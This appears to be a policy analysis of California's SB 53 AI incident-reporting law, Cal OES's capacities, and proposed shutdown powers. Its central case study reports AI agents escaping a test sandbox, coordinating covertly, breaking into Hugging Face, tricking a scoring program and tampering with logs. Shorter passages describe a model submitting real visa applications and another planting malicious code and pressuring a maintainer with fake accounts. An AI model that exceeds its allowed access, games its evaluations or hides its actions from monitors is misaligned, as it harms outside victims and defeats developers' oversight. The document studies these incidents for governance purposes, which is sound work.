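The office as a whole has some staffing problems. Cal OES's *2025 Leadership Accountability Report*, dated nine days before SB 53 took effect, identifies the workforce as the office's main risk. About 11 percent of employees were within five years of being eligible to retire, and nearly 38 percent were 50 or older. These figures cover all employees, so the cybersecurity staff may be in a better position. The report warns that disasters and vacancies could further strain the remaining staff, but it does not mention AI. If a serious AI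 incident happened during a bad wildfire season, the same senior managers would have to deal with both.

The state is adding some expertise. Cal-CSIC will use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems, strengthen networks and respond to attacks, according to *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (Governor of California, 2026). The announcement includes no budget or staff numbers. The program is meant to defend networks, not to review developers' reports, but people who learn how AI agents attack should be better at judging a report of such an attack.

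State security staff have also begun using AI models. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the state's security operations center had quickly found 40 vulnerabilities with the company's standard models (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). But finding flaws in software is quite different from working out why a model deceived its developer and whether it will do so again.

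Round-the-clock threat monitoring has become harder to get from outside the state. For more than two decades, a federally funded center provided it to state and local governments at no direct cost. According to the Governor of California's announcement, the federal funding ended in late 2025 and the center is moving to paid services.

Cal OES does not appear to have published the number of AI reports it has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, which helped write the law. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that she told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

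The first official count of reviewed incidents is due on 1 January 2027. A count of zero might mean that nothing serious had happened, that developers had failed to report, or that the definition of an incident was too narrow. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, warned soon after Newsom signed SB 53 that its high bar for reporting might leave governments less able to address future harms.

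The annual report also doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many Cal OES received. A large developer on the standard three-month schedule should have sent about three by December 2026, which could give Cal OES useful information about unreleased models even if no one has reported an incident.

### What the office can and cannot do

SB 53 requires Cal OES to review every incident report from a developer, but it does not define "review" or set a deadline. An official could therefore comply by reading a report the evening it arrives or a month later. The office can then store the report, limit who sees it, share it with certain other parts of government and include it in the annual statistics.

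If Cal OES officials think a report is false, they can pass it to the Attorney General, who can sue. SB 53 does not authorize the office to enter a data center, copy a model's activity logs, question engineers or make a developer answer a follow-up question. It also does not let the office order a company to pause a model or fine a company for a late report.

A general California statute lets the heads of state departments issue subpoenas on matters within their jurisdiction. Cal OES might be able to use it to demand a developer's records, but the developer could dispute its authority to do so, and getting a court to enforce the subpoena could take weeks. In an emergency, Cal OES would probably have to rely on the developer's cooperation. Most developers would presumably help, since refusing during an attack would look terrible later.

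The office can take some useful steps without the developer's cooperation. If a report describes an agent breaking into outside networks, Cal-CSIC can check state systems for signs of the same attack. Officials can alert the governor's office, federal investigators and the state agencies responsible for water or health. They can also prepare for the consequences, for example by finding out which hospitals could run for a few days without computers.

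Warning the likely victims is harder. Cal-CSIC normally works with cities and private companies, but SB 53 does not list them among the bodies that may receive incident reports. The office could perhaps warn them in its own words, but if it left out technical details to protect the developer's trade secrets, a city's engineers might not know what to look for.

The warning could also come too late. Guru told the hearing that in 2018 hackers took roughly two months, on average, to begin using a new software flaw, but by 2023 they took only about five days. Now they often start before a fix exists. A report that arrives on the fifteenth day may help officials understand such an attack but will seldom help prevent it.

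Late reports are more useful for planning. California Government Code section 11549.65 requires Cal OES, as appropriate, to analyze the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties, and to give the analysis to the governor. Two or three detailed incident reports would probably improve that work considerably, even if each arrived after the event.

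Cal OES may also soon have to consider whether to accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force said in October that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials.

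SB 53 doesn't require the office to accept any federal standard, so it could insist on getting copies of the reports sent to the federal government before it accepts one. This is probably the most bargaining power the office has under the law.

### An emergency office or a technical regulator

A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 said the reporting channel should ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". Cal OES is a natural choice for addressing them because it already knows how to reach hospitals, utilities and fire departments at any hour. In a blackout, for example, people on ventilators need the same help whether the cause is an AI agent or a storm.

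Companies may also be more candid with an office that cannot punish them. American aviation has a system based on this idea, in which pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licenses. The comparison is imperfect because Cal OES can pass a developer's report to the Attorney General.

The case for a technical regulator is that someone has to judge whether the developer's account is right. If a developer reports that a model switched off part of its monitoring and that engineers have contained the problem, an AI specialist would ask whether other copies behave the same way, whether the agent still has any working passwords, and whether it could have altered the logs the engineers relied on. An emergency manager might reasonably accept the word "contained", because crews can check on the ground whether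 a wildfire is contained.

Early drafts of SB 1047 would have created such a regulator, the Frontier Model Division. New York's RAISE Act also provides for a regulator, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second version of the law would give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models, require independent audits and possibly limit the computing resources companies use. Officials with those powers would know a good deal about a company's systems before anything went wrong.

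A new regulator would take time to build, though, would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and would have little experience responding to emergencies at any hour. California could instead have Cal OES take the call and coordinate the response while a small group of AI specialists works out what the model is doing. Those specialists could work at Cal OES or GovOps, but they would need to be on call, and SB 53 does not provide for such a group.

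### Deciding which reports are urgent

Cal OES needs to triage reports, deciding which to handle first. In a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list triage among the choices California has to make at the start, along with which companies to cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be. They expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They also write that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

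At least one Cal OES employee has worked on these questions. Michael Chen was in the study's writing group while at the University of Oxford and now works at the office. Mark Ghilarducci, a former director of Cal OES, was in the study's advisory group.

Cal OES probably gets too few reports from developers to have trouble keeping up with them. It is harder to spot a report that needs action that night, when it arrives through the same portal as routine summaries and perhaps minor complaints from the public about chatbots. A report can also leave out basic facts, such as whether the incident is still going on, so a reviewer may first have to find someone at the company to ask.

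*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organization GovAI, proposes changes that would give reviewers more information. It recommends that governments require reports of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and require independent investigations of the serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make plans to fix what went wrong, and officials would check that they had done so. The brief also suggests trying legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

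An incident Hoefer describes shows why near misses are worth reporting. During a test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and Anthropic disclosed this publicly in October. The department processed none of them and nobody was hurt, so SB 53 probably did not require a report. But the test should not have let the model reach a live government website, and the next model to do so might do something worse.

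More reports would also mean more work, and if California adopted GovAI's recommendations without adding staff, Cal OES could overlook an urgent report among dozens of minor ones. A short list of questions at the top of the form, such as whether the model is still running, would help prevent this at almost no cost.

### Chemical spills and nuclear emergencies

California already has a much faster system for reporting chemical spills, and Cal OES runs part of it. The state's Health and Safety Code requires a business that discovers a release or threatened release of a hazardous material to report it immediately to a local agency and to Cal OES. A company whose tank is about to fail, for example, has to call before anything leaks. Calls to Cal OES go to the California State Warning Center, which is staffed day and night.

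Federal rules require a nuclear plant to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes after its operators have indications that conditions have passed a preset limit. The plant then has 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. It must notify the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission right after that, and no more than an hour after the declaration. These rules apply to Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear power plant.

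| Event | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who must hear first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous-material release | Discovery of an actual or threatened release | Immediately | Local agency and State Warning Center |
| Nuclear plant emergency | The plant's declaration of an emergency | 15 minutes | State and local authorities |
| AI incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of that risk | 24 hours | An appropriate authority |
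| Any other critical safety incident | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | Cal OES |

The short deadlines work partly because the first report can be brief. A company reporting a spill gives the location, the material, a rough quantity and any hazards it knows about, but doesn't have to explain the cause. For some larger releases, it also sends a written account within 30 days. SB 53 has no two-stage system, and its 15-day deadline is presumably meant to give the developer time to investigate.

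Preset triggers matter even more, because operators don't have to decide whether a disaster is likely. Engineers and regulators settled that question years earlier, without time pressure. Federal law lists a reportable quantity for each of hundreds of chemicals, such as 10 pounds for chlorine and 100 pounds for ammonia. Nuclear plants have written lists of the instrument readings and events that call for each of four classes of emergency. Losing all outside power for 15 minutes, for example, typically puts a plant in the lowest class.

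Under SB 53, a developer may have to decide during an incident whether a model's deception shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". That decision could easily take a week.

Simple triggers for AI are harder to write because no instrument measures how dangerous a model is. But developers can observe some warning signs directly, such as a closed test environment contacting the internet, an unexplained copy of a model's weights, or an agent using a password that nobody gave it. Many of these events would turn out to be harmless. The same is true of the lowest class of nuclear emergency, which lets officials hear about a problem early without having to evacuate anyone.

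Meeting short deadlines also requires people to be available at both the company and the state office. A nuclear plant always has trained operators on duty who know whom to call. An AI company has engineers on call, but the person with permission to tell the government may be a lawyer who isn't. The State Warning Center could take calls about AI incidents as well as chemical spills, which would be much cheaper than staffing a new desk. Its staff would need a page of questions to ask and the phone number of someone who can understand the answers.

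Drills show whether these arrangements work. Nuclear plants hold emergency exercises with state and local authorities every two years and test their communication links monthly, so people are likely to find a wrong telephone number before they need it. SB 53 doesn't require drills, but Cal OES could invite the few large developers to join one. The drill could start with an unannounced call on a Sunday night to see how long it takes to reach someone who can stop a model.

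Fast notification would achieve less for AI than it does for chemical leaks. When a chlorine tank leaks, the caller gives an address, and a fire crew with the right equipment drives there. An AI agent may be running on rented machines in several states, and there is no equivalent crew to send. Cal OES would need to know in advance whom to call at each developer and the large cloud companies.

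## The first test: OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers in a version with more safeguards.

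About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) quotes a Hugging Face statement that they also accessed five customer datasets. Nobody seems to have been hurt, and Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

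### Warning signs from May to July

The agents began to misbehave in May, during training. On 12 May, one of them needed a missing file and left a note on an internal OpenAI service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and started leaving their own, although OpenAI intended them to work separately. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission.

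An OpenAI team noticed both problems in late May. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. They traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents overloaded the internal service and it failed. On 5 July, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

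OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of those signs should have led to an earlier response. It says the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In July, it already had similar monitors on many training runs, but not on these tests.

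### The break-in and its discovery

OpenAI dates the break-in from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction dates the start of the hacking to 9 July. The difference may depend on whether the agents' preparations are counted as part of the break-in. The newspaper and the state's later lawsuit both say the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days.

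Hugging Face detected the attack itself, using AI to sort through its security alerts. It stopped the attack two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. It could have filed a report through Cal OES's public portal, but without being able to tell the office which developer to contact.

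OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Its technical report dates this contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them while responding to the break-in. The companies then compared other evidence and realized they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, eight weeks after its staff first saw agents reach the internet.

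Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realized its role on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's notice, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. If so, the company knew four days earlier than it says. OpenAI's account is more detailed, and its request on 20 July to cancel credentials would be odd if it already knew. But most of the evidence for that account comes from OpenAI.

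OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to identify them. It halted the hacking tests soon after it investigated the alert of 19 July. By 23 July, its staff had reported shutting down all work that used the same family of research models. They then found another, little-used version from that family and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack. All of these models were on systems OpenAI managed.

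It is less clear when OpenAI told the authorities. Fox Business reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, while *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face went to local police. On 23 July, The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told the White House or federal agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It is unclear whether those authorities included Cal OES.

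### The state's position

Jonathan Snow, who runs Cal OES's homeland security division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That is true, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the law. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Legislators had set those thresholds higher than any incident up to that point.

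Snow also spoke before some of the most relevant evidence was public. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, along with a separate report by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents worked for days on ways to trick the program that scored the test and tried to tamper with logs. Cal OES does not seem to have publicly reconsidered its position since then.

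Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance. Neither requires him to show that the break-in was a critical safety incident under SB 53. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to fine each of the two OpenAI entities he sued $2,500 per violation.

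The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta's office also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

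Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If he can prove that they did this in the July incident, that would support part of the case that OpenAI had to report the incident.

### The three kinds of incident that require harm

The Hugging Face break-in caused no known injuries or enormous losses, which seems to rule out three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident.

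**Unauthorized access to model weights.** Even if the agents had copied the weights of every unreleased OpenAI model, this would not have counted, because nobody was hurt.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, which is the sort of conduct this category covers. But Hugging Face only had to rebuild some machines, replace credentials and hire investigators, which would have cost far less than the law's $1 billion threshold.

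Experts disagreed about whether the incident was a loss of control. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the agents had cheated on a task they were given, rather than run amok. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organization Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair description because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

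The agents were certainly outside the limits OpenAI had set. It is less clear whether OpenAI could promptly stop them. It ended the tests fairly quickly once it investigated, but it had let them run for days without knowing what the agents were doing. It makes little difference to the victim whether a developer cannot stop its model or does not know it needs to. SB 53 does not settle whether a developer that does not know counts as unable to stop its model, but the question did not matter here because nobody was injured.

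### The deception clause

That leaves the deception clause. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident might meet one or more of the clause's conditions, but they doubted that it met them all. The evidence published in August strengthens the case for reporting, though the case is still not clear.

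The first requirement is that the model use deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything, and noted that the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task. The agents' attempts to trick the scoring program and tamper with logs now look like fairly good evidence of deception. OpenAI built the test, so the agents were trying to mislead OpenAI about how they had done on it.

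The deception must also be aimed at getting around the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI has a better argument here, because the agents seem to have tampered with logs mainly to pass off their cheating as a real solution. A lawyer could argue that a scoring program measures a model's ability and does not control or monitor it. But a developer that uses logs to check what its agents did is monitoring them, whatever the agents' reason for changing the logs. A court told to interpret the law liberally might well prefer the second reading.

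The clause excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their reading fits the text better. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking skills against specific targets, not to find out whether agents would deceive their developer, and it did not plan for them to attack a real company. If the exception covered any behavior during any test, developers would never have to report unexpected deception during testing, when they are most likely to find it.

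Finally, the deception has to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet. The losses were limited, and the condition must require more than a slight increase in risk, since most improvements in a model's abilities make a disaster somewhat more likely.

Others thought the incident showed a serious increase in danger. The founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading of OpenAI's risk policy, the models had reached "critical", the policy's highest danger level. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about this. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed autonomous agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". That statement would make it somewhat awkward for OpenAI to argue that the incident revealed no material increase in risk.

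OpenAI could still argue that breaking into a website for programmers falls far short of killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Its best defense seems to be that the clause depends on what the deception itself demonstrated, while most of the alarming evidence concerns the hacking. The agents' tampering with logs was much less impressive than their attack on Hugging Face, and a judge might not treat the two as a single episode.

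So Cal OES's conclusion is defensible, but the incident was closer to the threshold than the office's statements suggest. The conditions are also hard to apply early on. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer may need a long investigation to establish whether its model was deceptive, although incident reports are supposed to help answer such questions.

### When a report would have been due

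If the break-in had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it to report it to Cal OES. The 24-hour deadline would not have applied, because there was no sign of an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

OpenAI says it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so a report under SB 53 would have been due by 4 August. It disclosed the break-in publicly on 21 July, two weeks before that deadline. If it had known since 16 July, as Reuters' sources claimed, the report would have been due by 31 July, still after the public disclosure. However, that disclosure was a blog post rather than a report to Cal OES.

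The earlier warning signs lead to very different dates:

| What OpenAI had discovered | Date | 15 days later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents using a message board and reaching the internet | About 26 May | About 10 June |
| Suspicious activity in the research network, linked to the hacking test | 27 June | 12 July |
| Administrator-level control of an internal service | 5 July | 20 July |
| Probable link between its agents and the attack on Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August |

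The late-May activity and the 27 June alert were separate events from the break-in, so OpenAI would have had to report them only if they qualified as critical safety incidents on their own. The case that they did is weak, since much of the evidence of deception comes from July. If they had qualified, a report on the May activity would have reached Cal OES a month before the break-in, and a report on the June alert would have been due while agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

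OpenAI could also have argued that it discovered the deception only when investigators finished studying the logs in late August, which would have put the deadline in September.

A timely incident report would not have helped Hugging Face much, because the company had ended the attack a week before OpenAI learned of its own role. The incident report would also have had to include only four pieces of information. OpenAI's technical report, which no law required, told the public far more.

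However, according to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research agreed at OpenAI's request not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The public knows much more about what the agents did than about why the warnings in May and June did not stop them.

### The same facts under SB 1047

SB 1047 would have handled the incident differently because it did not require harm or deception. Either a covered model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls could have been enough. OpenAI had asked its models to attack test targets, not Hugging Face, and its attempt to isolate them failed. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so both were presumably large and expensive enough to be covered.

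The incident would also have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as a disaster caused by a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably be a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The agents had therefore done, on a smaller scale, what the bill was meant to prevent.

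Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, though OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk much as it could under SB 53.

Counting from 20 July, the 72-hour deadline would have required a report to the Attorney General by 23 July. OpenAI's announcement also came within that period. The bill might have made more difference on 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. If that was a critical failure of controls that raised the risk of disaster, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the main break-in. The Attorney General would not have had to act on it, but OpenAI's lawyers and senior managers would have had to look at the problem, and they might have asked whether the hacking tests should have restarted.

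### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as SB 53 does, according to Arnold and Llerena. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore raise the same arguments in all three states.

New York's law was originally closer to SB 1047. Alex Bores, the assemblymember who sponsored it, wrote that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Booth reported that Bores blamed lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and Andreessen Horowitz for the narrower version the governor signed. The signed version gives large developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days under SB 53, but the shorter deadline only helps if the incident is reportable.

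Neither law was in force in July 2026. Both take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

| Law | Was the break-in reportable? | Report due, counting from 20 July | Effective date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably | 23 July | Would normally have been 1 January 2025 |
| SB 53 | No, according to Cal OES, though the deception clause is arguable | 4 August, if reportable | 1 January 2026 |
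| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition as SB 53 | None in 2026; 72 hours once in force | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same definition as SB 53 | None in 2026 | Start of 2027 |

A shared definition makes compliance easier because companies can assess an incident once for all three states. It also means that all three will miss any incident the definition excludes. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the laws, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. But the states will learn little from incident reports if hardly any incidents qualify.

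### A similar incident in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July 2026 while testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model was no less likely to attack if told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty" in an assessment that October. Although deception was central to the incident, SB 53 probably did not require a report, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived a stranger rather than its developer.

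### Whether the threshold is too high

Wiener became more critical of his compromise. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but did not consider the work finished. By September he was among those telling Mission Local that abandoning SB 1047 had been a mistake. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he said of people who had dismissed the risks as science fiction.

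Others agreed with him. Bores called the veto a mistake, arguing that governments should plan their response before an attack. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at the AI policy group Encode AI, thought SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and made companies do more to prevent such incidents. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have put state AI policy about two years ahead.

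These arguments concern the whole of SB 1047. The bill would probably have required a report, and its annual audits might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment. But its shutdown requirement would not have helped while OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking anyone. Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another California member of Congress, did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 strengthened too.

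There are good reasons for a fairly high threshold. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. If every escape from a test environment were reportable, Cal OES might have received more than 80 reports from OpenAI alone, many of them about agents that did nothing harmful.

Reports can also reveal how to attack a company. The July incident involved previously unknown flaws in software that many other organizations may use. A detailed report filed before the vendor had fixed those flaws would have been valuable to hackers. Engineers might also have to write reports while still trying to stop an attack.

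Arnold and Llerena think these problems are manageable. Developers could send a simple notice during an incident and the details afterward, and could combine or anonymize reports on less serious events. SB 53 already keeps incident reports confidential and asks for very little detail. Because reporting takes little work, the case for a high threshold is weaker.

A threshold that excluded the Hugging Face break-in seems too high, even if a good one would exclude most of the other 80 incidents. The agents attacked an outside company for days, and OpenAI learned of its role only after Hugging Face had stopped them. California could require reports of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems without requiring one every time an agent cheats on a test. The GovOps report proposes changes to SB 53's definition.

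The present arrangement also discourages voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published far more than the law required, and Bonta later cited some of its disclosures in his lawsuit. When KQED reported on the incident in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. The others may have had none or chosen not to disclose them.

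## The 2026 proposal to let the state order a shutdown

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In August 2026, a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, the company called for a stronger SB 53.

On 9 September, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. OpenAI also supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A capability-based rule depends on what a model can do, such as break into well-defended networks, whereas SB 1047 and SB 53 both rely on the amount of computing used in training.

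OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a later policy paper, is more specific. It recommends that governments harmonize their transparency and accountability rules for frontier developers, strengthen the public institutions that test models before release, and set security requirements for companies that host and run other developers' models. SB 53 covers only companies that train models, although a stolen or escaped copy might well end up on a hosting company's servers.

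The paper's three main aims are accountability, cyber defense and "pacing", which means making sure that safety keeps up with AI's abilities. Pacing includes some kind of government intervention, but a state power to order shutdowns is not one of the three aims. OpenAI has an interest in rules that also bind its competitors and do not vary from state to state, but it had been one of SB 1047's most prominent opponents and was now asking for stricter regulation.

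### Newsom's order of September 2026

On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26. The Governor of California's order told GovOps to advise him on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of several changes to state law. He asked about four in particular:

- placing independent verification organizations inside the labs of large frontier developers
- having outsiders verify the safety documents that developers already file
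- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which a verification organization would check on an ongoing basis
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents

The last item was to cover "recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". Cal OES had said in August that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's threshold, so Newsom was in effect asking how to lower the threshold.

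LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The clearest example is the shutdown requirement. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a shutdown capability and an annual audit, while Newsom now asked about continuous checks. He had not criticized the shutdown requirement in his veto message, so he could return to it without contradicting that message. But he had objected to regulating models by size, and the order's main category, large frontier developers, depends on computing power and revenue.

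A CalMatters commentary in the Santa Monica Daily Press's *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026) argued that the state would need more than a kill switch to keep AI under control. GovOps seems to have agreed, since its report covers much more than shutdowns.

Newsom set a deadline of 16 November. On 23 September, less than eight weeks before it, he announced a panel of four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, who are scholars of technology and its governance. GovOps also consulted Cal OES, and released the report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", on 18 November.

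### Risk containment protocols and who would test them

The GovOps report recommends that developers prepare a risk containment protocol with several levels of response. This is more useful than a single switch because a developer could deal with a small problem, for example by pausing one agent, without stopping its whole model. Staff are also likely to act sooner if the first step causes little disruption. However, they could start at too low a level and lose hours escalating, so a good protocol would also explain when to skip levels.

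The 2026 proposal would require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost. SB 1047 required developers to have this capability but did not require them to demonstrate it.

Independent verification organizations would test models during training, development and deployment, so testing would start well before the public disclosures that SB 53 requires at release.

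These organizations have to be both expert and independent, which may be hard. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers so that they keep getting access. Stan (2026) writes in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI paid for the credits METR used in its own inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. The headline put the cost at $400,000 in tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models.

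GovOps proposes that the state license the organizations and revoke the license of any that lose their independence or expertise. It also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to them, so that a developer could not hire the most lenient one. Assignment seems the stronger safeguard, because officials may struggle to prove that an auditor has been too friendly to a developer. An auditor has less reason to favor a developer if it does not depend on that developer for its next contract.

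Some of the report's standards would apply to all AI developers. The Legislature had already acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A five-person startup would presumably have lighter duties than OpenAI, and the requirement to demonstrate a shutdown is aimed at large systems.

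### How a shutdown order would work

Under the GovOps proposal, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if a developer could not or would not contain the danger. A court could review the order afterward, whereas SB 1047 would have required the Attorney General to persuade a judge first.

A developer that will not act is the simpler case. Suppose a model is breaking into hospital networks, and its developer wants another day to investigate because a shutdown would disrupt thousands of customers. The state could overrule the developer. Few companies would refuse outright, so a bill would have to define when delay counts as refusal. Legislators could give the developer a fixed time, perhaps an hour, to show that it has the model under control.

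Ordering a developer to stop its model achieves little if the developer cannot stop it. The order would also have to reach whoever can, such as the cloud company whose machines are running the model. Cloud companies would need to know in advance that they might receive such an order and how to check that it is genuine.

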